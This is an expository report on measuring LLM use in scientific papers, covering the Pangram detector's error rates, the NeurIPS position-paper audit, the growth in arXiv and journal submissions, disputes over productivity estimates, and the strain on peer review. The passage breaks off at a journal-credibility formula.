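The biomedical figures are more than a year newer than the computer science ones, so the table does not show that biologists use LLMs more than computer scientists. He and Bu (2025) compared fields using the same mixture model in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which covered 5.2 million papers from leading journals. AI text grew fastest in the physical sciences, a category that includes computer science and mathematics, and more slowly in the social sciences.

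LLM use also varies between sections of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found signs of LLM use in 68% of discussion passages but only 32% of methods passages. For 2025 as a whole, they estimate that 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of LLM use, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries. Estimates for individual countries ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea.

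None of these numbers is a count of machine-written papers. He and Bu say that their method cannot distinguish language polishing, which most journals allow, from ghostwriting. The sleep paper that an LLM only polished could count towards the 89%, just as the one-prompt version could. The supervised version might not count at all, because the researcher wrote the text herself, even though an agent did the analysis. A rising share of AI prose is therefore poor evidence of how much research AI is doing. It also cannot show whether a particular author used AI, since a person may write "delves" without help.

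### How a detector scores one paper

Early detectors mostly measured how predictable each word was, since LLMs favour likely words. Pangram, the detector that the cancer journals used, is a neural network that learned from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes its training with "synthetic mirrors", AI texts made to resemble particular human ones. Because the texts in each pair are so alike, the network has to learn differences in style rather than subject. The training concentrates on human texts that the network still misclassifies.

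In a post about their use of Pangram, the chairs of a track at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, explain how the software scores papers (NeurIPS, 2026). It divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI text. It flags any window above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows it flags. A score of 100% means it flagged every window, which can happen even if people wrote many of the sentences.

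Newer versions of Pangram also attach a confidence level. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes Pangram's warning that this level "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so an editor who reads "high confidence" cannot translate it into, say, a 95% chance that AI wrote the paper.

Pangram says that version 4 of its detector wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000 (0.0041%), based on a test of a million English texts from the web (The Decoder, 2026). Outside tests have used far fewer texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and had four LLMs each write a matching set. At a threshold of 0.5, an earlier version of Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which LLM wrote them. GPTZero, a competitor, wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human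 passages, and an older open-source detector flagged 95%.

Jabarian and Imas also suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. A university that might expel someone would choose a lower cap than a website removing fake reviews. Even with a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only around 1% of the text from most of the models.

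The test used news articles, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and included no research papers. Even with no errors among 1,992 passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.15%. In a later test by Epoch AI, a research group, Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages, but only 165 of these were scientific, which is too few to rule out a 1% error rate on scientific writing.

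A detector's error rate can rise sharply on text unlike its benchmark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram with thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text. On web pages that the study treated as human-written, the false-positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained machine-written text, so the true rates are probably lower. Research papers also contain material that detectors may misjudge. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts reference lists and AI translations outside the detector's scope and warns about errors in text extracted from PDF files.

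### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are machine-written. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written papers and has a false positive rate of 1% will correctly flag 950 papers and wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 human-written papers. About 9% of the flagged papers are therefore human-written, even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

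If a publisher screens 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written papers and has a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 450 papers, almost a third of all those it flags. The share of mistakes also depends on how common machine-written papers are. If there were only 100 among the 10,000, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 95 papers correctly and 99 wrongly, so a flagged paper would more likely be human-written than machine-written. At the false positive rate Pangram reports for version 4, the publisher could expect less than one wrongly flagged paper in the whole batch.

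That last calculation is too optimistic for today's submissions. Companies measure false positives on text that no AI has touched, while many of the 9,000 honest papers will have had an LLM correct their English. The publisher needs to know how often the detector flags these corrected papers, which is harder to measure.

### The NeurIPS audit

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting experiments. For 2026, its chairs required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They then ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 969 submissions and found that 28.2% scored 100%.

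The share of NeurIPS position papers scoring at least 90% on Pangram, an AI-text detector, rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7%. The chairs had expected far fewer. As a check, they ran Pangram on 159 papers on similar subjects from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored 50% or more.

Long windows can exaggerate the amount of AI text, since one AI paragraph may cause the software to flag 300 words. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%.

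Some of the drop from 42.7% to 12.7% occurred because the shorter windows missed AI text. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. Missing three in ten would have reduced 42.7% only to about 30%. Ten papers is a small sample, but many of the submissions behind the rest of the drop probably mixed human and AI passages.

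The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, using the shorter windows. They rejected 77 solely for scoring at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had a further warning sign, such as an author with another rejected submission. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or left out the required statement. The chairs let authors submit earlier drafts of 123 more papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, to prove that AI had added no new substance.

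Combining the score with other evidence made the decisions fairer than a single cut-off would have. But the 178 rejections could not normally be appealed, which was the weak point because a version history might have cleared some of the papers.

### Polished prose and non-native writers

Whether flagging a paper polished with AI is a mistake depends on the editor's rule. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two ways of labelling lightly edited text, as AI text or as human text with assistance, and treats error rates from the two as not comparable. A detector might do well under one definition and badly under the other.

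To test whether Pangram flags text that an LLM has only edited or translated, the NeurIPS chairs had an LLM proofread, copy-edit, restructure or translate passages from ten older papers. Pangram flagged none of the results, but it did flag passages that an LLM had written from a one-sentence plan. This is encouraging, but with ten passages per task, the true error rate for any one kind of editing could be as high as one in four.

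Zhang (2026), in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, describes a test by *Nature* with less reassuring results. The test used an article by Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, who had written the draft, asked an AI tool to polish it and then edited it again. An earlier version of Pangram scored the article at 100%, and version 4 scored it at 96%. *Nature* also found that the same passage could score differently alone than as part of the full article.

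*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled about 3% of human-written, AI-polished peer reviews as fully AI-generated. The reviews were around 350 words long, so most fitted into one window, whereas a paper might have twenty. At that rate, if errors in different windows were independent, a polished paper of twenty windows would have a 46% chance of at least one being flagged but almost no chance of ten. Acting on one flagged window would then be reckless, but acting on a paper with most of its windows flagged would be fairly safe. However, the errors may not be independent, because the same person's style runs through the whole paper. Polished prose that triggers the detector once may trigger it on every page, as Vicario's apparently did.

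Labels for mixed writing need particular care. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI, but their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as signs of AI use.

People writing in a second language have long faced a higher risk of being falsely flagged by detectors. Detectors that look for predictable words can mistake a writer's limited vocabulary for an LLM's, and some universities stopped or restricted their use partly for this reason. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native speakers. However, Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so earlier versions had evidently produced some.

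A detector can be unfair even if it treats everyone's unaided writing equally. Researchers who are not native English speakers have more reason to ask an LLM for polishing or translation, and the estimates for 2025 suggest that LLM use is about twice as common in papers from their countries. If a detector wrongly flags the same proportion of polished papers everywhere, it will flag about twice as many of them per thousand submissions from these countries. A journal that permits polishing would then be penalising authors for something it allows. The journal could measure the problem by running the detector on papers whose drafts it has seen and comparing the errors for different groups of authors.

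### What a score can justify

When a well-tested detector flags most of a long paper, an editor has good reason to think that AI produced much of the prose, which is enough to start an inquiry. According to Zhang, the cancer research association questioned one peer reviewer after a suspicious result, and the reviewer admitted using AI. Pangram itself advises institutions to look at drafts, notes and revision histories alongside the score.

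A venue that bans AI-written prose might reasonably reject a paper for a very high detector score if it has tested the detector on the kind of papers it receives and allows appeals. The NeurIPS chairs defend their ban by arguing that reviewers cannot tell whether authors have checked AI-written text. A detector score is relevant to that ban because the ban is about prose. The score would not support a finding of misconduct, which depends on what the author did and knew.

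A detector's score also doesn't show where the ideas came from. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on texts in which people had written up an AI system's ideas, and Pangram classified 96% of them as human. That was correct about the prose, but an editor who took it as proof of human research would have been wrong. A low score is weak evidence even of human writing, because editing can defeat detectors. Epoch AI found that detectors missed disguised AI text most often in scientific writing.

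The score has no bearing on whether the results are right. Someone would have to check the code behind the sleep paper just as carefully whether it scored 96% or zero.

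## How much submissions have grown and what part AI plays

A count of papers with AI-written prose includes many that their authors would have submitted anyway. To estimate how many papers AI has added, researchers have to compare the number submitted with the number that would have been submitted without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### Ten years of growth at arXiv

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The monthly figure doubled in eight years, to 20,569 in September 2024, and almost doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 42,152 in October, even though arXiv had just limited how many papers each person could submit.

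Submissions grew by an average of 9.6% a year during the first doubling and 40% a year during the second. If growth had stayed at 9.6%, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received about 15,650 more than that, which is 39% of the month's total and almost four-fifths of the increase since 2024.

That excess is a reasonable first estimate of what AI added, but it could be too low or too high. The eight-year trend already includes nearly two years when ChatGPT was available, so the baseline contains some AI-assisted growth. The excess also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2024.

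AI has become more popular as a research subject. 闻乐 (2026) reports arXiv figures showing that submissions to cs.AI, its category for papers about artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories together roughly doubled. Some of the growth in cs.AI must come from people moving into a popular field. This probably explains some of the growth in the other categories too, since they include machine learning and computer vision.

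Boboris writes that open repositories in general are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author per month, and that AI tools are contributing to it. This rise is better evidence of AI's influence than growth in total submissions, because having more researchers would increase the total but not the number per author. A change in publication incentives could also increase submissions per author.

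### One journal's submissions

Few journals publish much about the papers they reject, but the management journal *Organization Science* is an exception. In *More Versus Better*, its AI task force (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions the journal received from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, an AI-text detector whose developer gave them free credits and technical support. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high throughout, though there were many exceptions.

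Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The task force describes this as growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the earlier period includes a full year after the release. If AI had already begun to raise submissions during that year, the 42% would understate its effect.

Splitting the journal's totals at ChatGPT's release gives a smaller increase, from about 97 submissions a month to about 121, or 24%. This comparison is also flawed, because the earlier period includes 2021, when the pandemic had pushed submissions up, and the later one includes 2023, before most of the growth. The 42% figure is a fair measure of how much busier the journal became, but it isn't a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's effect.

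Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth to heavily AI-generated submissions, but their counts are consistent with lighter AI use playing a larger part. Abstracts scoring below 15% became less common, while every higher band grew. The band above 70% was still the smallest, with 473 of the 4,715 papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. More scored between 15% and 30%, where the task force thinks the researcher still does most of the creative work.

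| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Even if only papers with AI prose increased, that would not prove that AI caused the increase. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers a year, all written by people, and now receives 142, of which 80 show signs of AI. It may be that 42 of those 80 would not exist without AI, and that people would have written the other 38 unaided. But the figures would be the same if new researchers had joined the field and written 42 more papers, and researchers had used an LLM on 80 of the 142.

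The editors' decisions are better evidence of quality. Editors rejected papers with high AI scores far more often, probably without knowing that AI had written them. Lightly assisted papers did about as well as human ones; the small difference in invitations to revise could easily be chance. However, when the task force compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and desk rejection disappeared. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more, in which case the AI did not make the papers worse. Gartenberg and colleagues reply that the result for the journal is much the same, because it still has to deal with the papers.

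The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence and word length, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical abstract from 2026 would have been harder to read than about 90% of those from 2021. Because the comparison uses only two individual months, chance may have exaggerated the drop, but scores began falling around the time ChatGPT came out, after nearly ten years of little change. The score measures only how hard text is to read, and the AI text was better on other measures, with less passive voice and more specific detail.

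The study's best evidence about motives comes from business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests that they had started rewarding faculty for doing so. The task force matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but had responded less to the ranking. All 96 had access to the same AI tools.

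After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded to the ranking increased their submissions by about 0.1 a month more than the others, or roughly 1.2 papers a year for each school. Hardly any of the difference came from human-written papers, and more than half came from papers scoring between 15% and 30%. Without the schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference falls by a third and is only weakly significant. The task force acknowledges that its measure of incentives is noisy. It infers a school's current policy from what happened after 2005. Even so, the result suggests that people use AI to write more papers where their employers want more papers.

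### Do researchers who use AI post more papers?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed individual researchers to see whether their output changed after they started using LLMs. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They excluded the main AI subfields to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of AI tools.

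The researchers scored every abstract with a word-based detector and treated an author's first flagged paper as the date the author adopted AI. They then compared the author's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers. Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The researchers state that these figures do not establish cause, and that the date of adoption might itself depend on an author's productivity.

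*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this dependence alone can create an apparent gain. In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, nobody ever uses an LLM. Each month, each researcher has an even chance of posting two papers or none, so the average is one. A detector flags one paper in five at random.

In a typical month, 100 of the researchers post two papers each and the other 100 post none. Of those who post, 36 get at least one flag. The remaining 164 researchers post 128 papers between them, an average of 0.78 each. The month before a researcher's first flag must be one without a flag, so it also averages 0.78 papers. The months after the first flag can be with or without flags, so they average one paper. Comparing the two gives a rise of 28%, although nobody's habits have changed.

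The same thing happens with more realistic patterns of output. Suppose papers arrive at random at a steady average of μ a month (a Poisson distribution), and the detector flags each paper with probability p. The month before the first flag then averages μ(1 − p) papers and the months after it average μ, so the false gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1. This gain depends only on p, and is 25% if the detector flags one paper in five.

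Comparing adopters with authors who were never flagged does not remove the error. These authors have no flagged months, so their output looks steadily low and shows no jump to subtract. A perfect detector would not remove the error either, because it comes from using a paper to date the change in an author's output when that paper is itself counted in the output.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a gain in output of about 43%. When they replaced the LLM detector with random flags, the gain was about 35%. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%. Running the LLM detector on papers from before ChatGPT still gave about 12%. They claim only that this design would show a gain whether or not LLMs affect output.

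Kusumegi's team answered in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), accepting that the error is real but arguing that the tests exaggerate it. Authors who post more papers get more flags of any kind, so if LLMs do raise output, random flags will land disproportionately on LLM users and the tests will include some of the real effect. That objection is sound, but it does not apply to the 12% gain from before ChatGPT, when there was no such effect.

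The team then tested for a gain using methods that avoid the error or allow for it. The gain measured with the detector was about 13% larger than the gain measured with equally frequent random flags, or 20% larger with a stricter definition of AI use. The team also identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% under the stricter definition, while the same test on older data found no rise. This comparison has no control group, so the measured rise would include any general increase in posting between those years.

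The most cautious test compared new AI adopters with everyone who had not yet adopted it, including those who later did. The measured difference was 7%, but Kusumegi and colleagues expected this comparison to understate the true difference.

Together these tests suggest that authors who used the LLMs of 2023 and early 2024 posted between 7% and 25% more papers than they otherwise might have, well below the original estimates. The team again notes that none of its estimates is causal. For example, a researcher who has just finished three projects has more to write up and more reason to try ChatGPT, so she might have posted more papers anyway.

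### The surge in health papers

Papers that reuse public health data depart most clearly from earlier trends. Spick and colleagues counted papers mentioning 36 health and biomedical datasets and used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years. Their method, ARIMA, extends a series from its recent values and changes, so a dataset whose paper count was already growing gets a rising forecast. They looked for datasets whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval.

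Nine datasets qualified, among them NHANES and UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and health records from British volunteers. Papers using these datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025, based on the earlier trend, was about 11,400, so that trend accounts for about a quarter of the increase.

The typical dataset among the 36 was used in only 1.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Papers on genomics, which the researchers used as a control, increased by a factor of 1.4. Growth was uneven across the datasets. Papers using China's national survey of older people almost tripled, for example, while those using the equivalent American survey did not increase. A general rise in the number of scientists would not produce such uneven growth. LLMs alone would not either, because they can write up one survey as easily as another.

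Something must have directed people to particular datasets, probably ready-made templates. In 2022, 20% of papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, had "trends" in the title. By 2025, 69% did. Among the genomics papers, the share of titles containing any given word changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Across the nine datasets, the share of papers whose last-named author worked in China rose from 27% to 45%. This is consistent with both paper mills selling to customers there and honest researchers benefiting from help with English, and the counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

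Growth in papers using some datasets can be explained without AI. TriNetX, a network of hospital records, was new to most researchers during the years used for the forecast. *Mapping TriNetX-Based Real-World Evidence Publications by Clinical Domain and Study Purpose, 2018–2025* counted one paper in 2018 and 871 in 2025. A forecast based on a dataset's first few years will underestimate how many papers later use it, even if nobody uses AI. TriNetX accounts for nearly half of the growth in American papers that Spick and colleagues found, so part of the excess probably reflects a useful new resource.

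Formulaic papers may have some value. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, ask whether they are entirely without meaning, and point out that open survey data have been valuable for exploratory research. A link between sleep and blood pressure in a survey can be a reason to run a trial, provided the author reports how many other links they tested.

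### What wider access is worth

Some of the new papers come from people who always had results but struggled to publish them in English. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' language backgrounds from their names and institutions, a crude method. The apparent gain for authors with Asian names working in Asia ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with names the team classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. The dating error inflates all of these numbers. It might also explain some of the difference between the groups, because the detector flags more papers from a group that uses LLMs more, and a higher rate of flags creates a larger false gain.

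Still, cheap AI help with English probably benefits the people who used to spend time or money on it. They seem to benefit by writing more papers rather than by getting each one accepted more easily. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language already had more papers desk-rejected, and AI use did not narrow the gap.

AI may also lead researchers to a wider range of earlier work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books and that the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. They also found that after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening more books and more papers with few citations, compared with visitors from Google. This comparison does not depend on anyone's first flagged paper,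 so it avoids the dating error.

Avasthi (2026) argues that the rising number of papers partly reflects faster science. Researchers with lab automation, or with agents that run analyses overnight, can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Avasthi considers this human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. Some prolific authors have also told Times Higher Education that there are good explanations for their output. OpenAI's mathematics results show that faster production can include important work, although a company with an unreleased model is not a typical author.

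The same study by Kusumegi and colleagues suggests that much of the additional output is weaker. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The researchers followed preprints from 2023 onwards only until June 2024, and many good papers take longer than that to be published. But reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

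The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (March 2024) searched nearly 5.7 million articles for three leftover chatbot phrases and found them in about 0.00007%. It said many people would not call that a crisis, though it expected the number to grow. The search could catch only careless authors, so it gave little idea of how many papers AI was helping to produce. That early reassurance is now out of date, because methods have improved and growth has continued for two more years.

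In the ironically titled editorial *AI-Generated Scientific Papers: Crisis? What Crisis?* (2026), Bernard, the editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *eNeuro*, believes that there is a crisis and blames hiring committees and funders for rewarding publication counts. Bernard mentions estimates of hundreds of thousands of fake papers a year but gives no source. Bernard also argues that a statistically valid paper from an automated pipeline is not science, because nobody did any thinking. This judgement about what science ought to be does not depend on how common such papers are.

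### How much of the growth is due to AI

Rough limits for AI's share of the increase in arXiv submissions since 2024 are 9% and 79%. If the old trend had continued and every author's output had risen 7% from using an LLM, the lowest figure in the reply from Kusumegi's team, arXiv would have received about 26,400 submissions in September 2026, and AI would account for roughly 9% of the increase. With the highest figure, 25%, there would have been about 30,900 submissions, and AI's share would be 31%. Its share would be 79% if AI caused all the growth above the trend.

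The two lower estimates assume that no authors had adopted LLMs by September 2024, which inflates them because many already had. But they are also based on tools that mainly helped with writing. By 2026 an agent could run the analysis and draft the whole paper, so the gain for each user could be several times larger. The 79% estimate doesn't account for growth from the boom in AI research, new incentives or new places to submit. For example, some authors who submitted to NeurIPS's position-paper track might have written nothing without it.

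AI probably accounts for more than half of arXiv's growth since 2024. Annual growth quadrupled within two years while submissions per author were rising, and no other known change seems large enough to explain most of that increase. But this estimate is a judgement based on timing, and a share of a third would also be consistent with the studies. It includes all uses of AI, from correcting a draft to generating a paper with one prompt.

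AI's share of the growth is harder to estimate at *Organization Science*. It could be anything from a small part of the 42% increase to more than all of it, if submissions would have fallen without AI. For the nine health datasets, about half of the papers published in 2025 were in excess of the number forecast. AI made those papers easier to write, but the uneven growth suggests that many would not exist without a template and an employer who counts publications.

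Submission counts also exaggerate the number of new papers. A manuscript that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions, and a weak paper is likely to be submitted more times than a good one. A firmer estimate of AI's effect would require an experiment, such as giving researchers access to an agent at randomly chosen dates and counting the distinct papers they finish.

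## What overload does to peer review

Each time authors submit a manuscript, somebody has to read it, even if other journals have already read and rejected it.

### Finding enough reviewers

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions a year, desk-rejects half and gets three reviews for each of the rest, so it needs 1,500 reviews. If submissions rise by 42%, as they did at *Organization Science*, it needs 2,130 to keep the same practice. If it can still find only 1,500, it can send out just 500 of its 1,420 submissions and must desk-reject the other 65%.

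If all 420 additional papers are hopeless and the editors can tell, nothing changes for the other 1,000. Otherwise the editors will reject some papers that they would once have sent to reviewers. Either way, the editors have 420 more manuscripts to read. Gartenberg and colleagues report that *Organization Science* increased the number of deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, roughly one every working day. They are volunteers, and other journals recruit from the same group.

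ICLR, the machine-learning conference, gives nearly every paper three or four reviews, so growth in submissions mostly means more work for reviewers. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers for the 2027 conference by early November 2026. Assuming three hours per review, that is about 188 years of full-time work. The number of papers had more than doubled in a year, while the average number of reviews per paper fell from about four to 3.09. ICLR also replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one.

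To estimate how this affected decisions, Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings and simulated the conference for each year. They treat a paper's quality as what its reviewers' opinions have in common, so the model cannot show whether the reviewers are right. In the simulations, reviewers rejected 13% of papers in the top tenth by quality in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and 4.7 of those points came from having fewer reviews and a coarser scale. Averaging three ratings on a four-level scale produces many ties, and 21% of the simulated papers landed exactly on the cut-off. The simulation breaks ties at random, but a real committee can discuss tied papers, so the actual decline may be smaller.

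Restoring the lost accuracy by returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would take reviewers about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### When good prose stops meaning much

An editor with ten minutes for a manuscript cannot check its analysis, so she looks for signs that the authors took care. Fluent writing used to be one of those signs because it took effort. It gave editors some information, but it unfairly counted against careful researchers who wrote in a second language. Anyone can now produce fluent prose with an LLM.

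Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI puts "a kind of sheen on articles" but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". An editor has to read well into such a paper to find that out.

The share of criticisms in ICLR reviews that concerned clarity fell from 24% in 2020 to 2022 to 10% in 2027, according to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026). The papers may have become clearer, or reviewers who use AI may raise different points.

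Better presentation is still associated with better ratings. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) compared reviewers of the same ICLR papers. When two reviewers gave a paper the same marks for soundness and contribution, the one who scored its presentation a point higher tended to rate it about 0.2 standard deviations higher overall. This does not prove that polish swayed reviewers, because a reviewer who likes a paper may score it higher on everything, and clear writing makes evidence easier to judge.

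At ICLR 2026, papers containing more AI text got worse reviews, according to Pangram, the maker of the detector. *Organization Science* also desk-rejected such papers more often. Reviewers evidently notice other weaknesses in these papers, though the prose gives little sign of them.

If reviewers have lost useful signals, their scores should predict a paper's later influence less well. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found such a decline for ICLR papers whose main contribution is a proof. The rank correlation between review scores and citations fell from 0.55 for 2019–2023 to 0.38 for 2024–2025, where 1 would mean that both put the papers in the same order.

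However, recent papers have had little time to collect citations, which can weaken the correlation even if reviewing has not changed. From 2025, ICLR also required each submission to have an author registered to review, which may have changed who reviewed the papers. The decline is consistent with a loss of signals, but it could have other causes.

ICLR's rating scale stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, and reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. But scores varied less from paper to paper, and the share of ratings that meant a clear accept fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that more of the papers were middling, or that reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. More uniformly polished writing could have the same effect.

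### How poor papers dilute good ones

A large enough increase in middling or poor papers damages a journal even if its reviewers judge as well as ever. Suppose they accept 30% of sound papers and 3% of poor ones. If 100 of each arrive, the journal accepts 30 sound papers and 3 poor ones, so 91% of what it publishes is sound. If the number of poor papers rises to 1,000, the journal accepts 30 of them, and only half of what it publishes is sound.

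To get back to 91%, the reviewers would have to cut their error rate on poor papers from 3% to 0.3% while reading 1,100 papers instead of 200. A journal with room for only 33 papers could raise its standards instead, but it would also lose some of the sound papers.

Editors at *Organization Science* have so far prevented most of this dilution. Nearly all the journal's published papers have abstracts that score below 15% on Pangram. But some rejected papers are published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the rejected manuscripts scoring above 70% had since appeared in other journals, none of them a leading one, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 15%. The 1.9% represents only about eight papers, so the comparison is shaky, but it fits the idea that a selective journal protects itself partly by shifting the problem to less selective ones.

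### When rewarding polish does harm

Authors also respond to what reviewers reward. Bichler and Gopal built a mathematical model to find out when a journal encourages more substantive research than an automated platform would. The platform runs the same technical checks as the journal, but nobody judges whether a paper is important.

In the model, an author divides her effort between substance, meaning whatever the paper establishes, and presentation. Reviewers respond to both. The journal does better than the platform only if

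s<sub>y</sub> / s<sub>x</sub> < L, where L = (κ + λρ) / (ρ + λχ)

The left side is the weight reviewers give presentation (s<sub>y</sub>) relative to substance (s<sub>x</sub>). On the right, κ and χ measure how burdensome presentation and substance are for the author, and ρ measures how much the two compete for the author's time. In the model, the value of research is the effort spent on substance minus a penalty, λ, for each unit of effort spent on presentation. If only substance matters, λ is zero and the threshold L becomes κ/ρ.

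For example, suppose substance takes 1 unit of effort, ρ is 0.1, and reviewers give presentation 0.4 times the weight of substance. If presentation also takes 1 unit, the threshold is 10, and the journal easily passes because 0.4 is far below it. If AI cuts the effort for presentation to 0.03, the threshold falls to 0.3, which is below 0.4, and the same reviewers now do harm. Polishing pleases them for so little effort that authors take time from the research to do more of it.

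The example works only if polishing takes far less effort than before but still takes some time. If an LLM can polish a paper almost instantly, ρ falls towards zero and polishing no longer competes with research, as Bichler and Gopal acknowledge. Easy polishing then does harm only if one counts the polish itself as waste, which λ allows for.

When polish becomes easier for everyone to produce, reviewers in the model may still give it at least as much weight as before. The model assumes that they draw the best inference they can from what they see, using only simple linear rules. Able researchers produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a clue to substance. As polish becomes easier to produce, able researchers add more of it, and differences in polish depend less on who happens to write well.

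A promise to ignore polish becomes more valuable as polish gets easier to produce. Without the promise, reviewers have good reason to reward polish, and each bit of reward draws more effort away from research as polish gets easier. In one of Bichler and Gopal's numerical examples, the parameter for how hard presentation is falls from 2 to 0.3, and the gain from ignoring presentation grows about a hundredfold from a very low starting point. Even in that example, the journal still does better than the platform without the promise.

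Ignoring polish also discards information, so the journal selects papers slightly less accurately, but the loss is small if reviewers read carefully. Bichler and Gopal suggest a review form that asks for the paper's contribution, its importance and the evidence before any overall recommendation.

There are two exceptions. If AI makes everyone's prose equally polished, polish no longer indicates ability, and reviewers have no reason to reward it. If poor papers are common and more polished than genuine ones, reviewers do better to treat polish as a warning sign than to ignore it.

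### How a journal's credibility can collapse

An acceptance is worth having only if readers trust the journal. Bichler and Gopal measure this trust by the share of accepted papers that are genuine contributions:

credibility = N / (N + ψZ)

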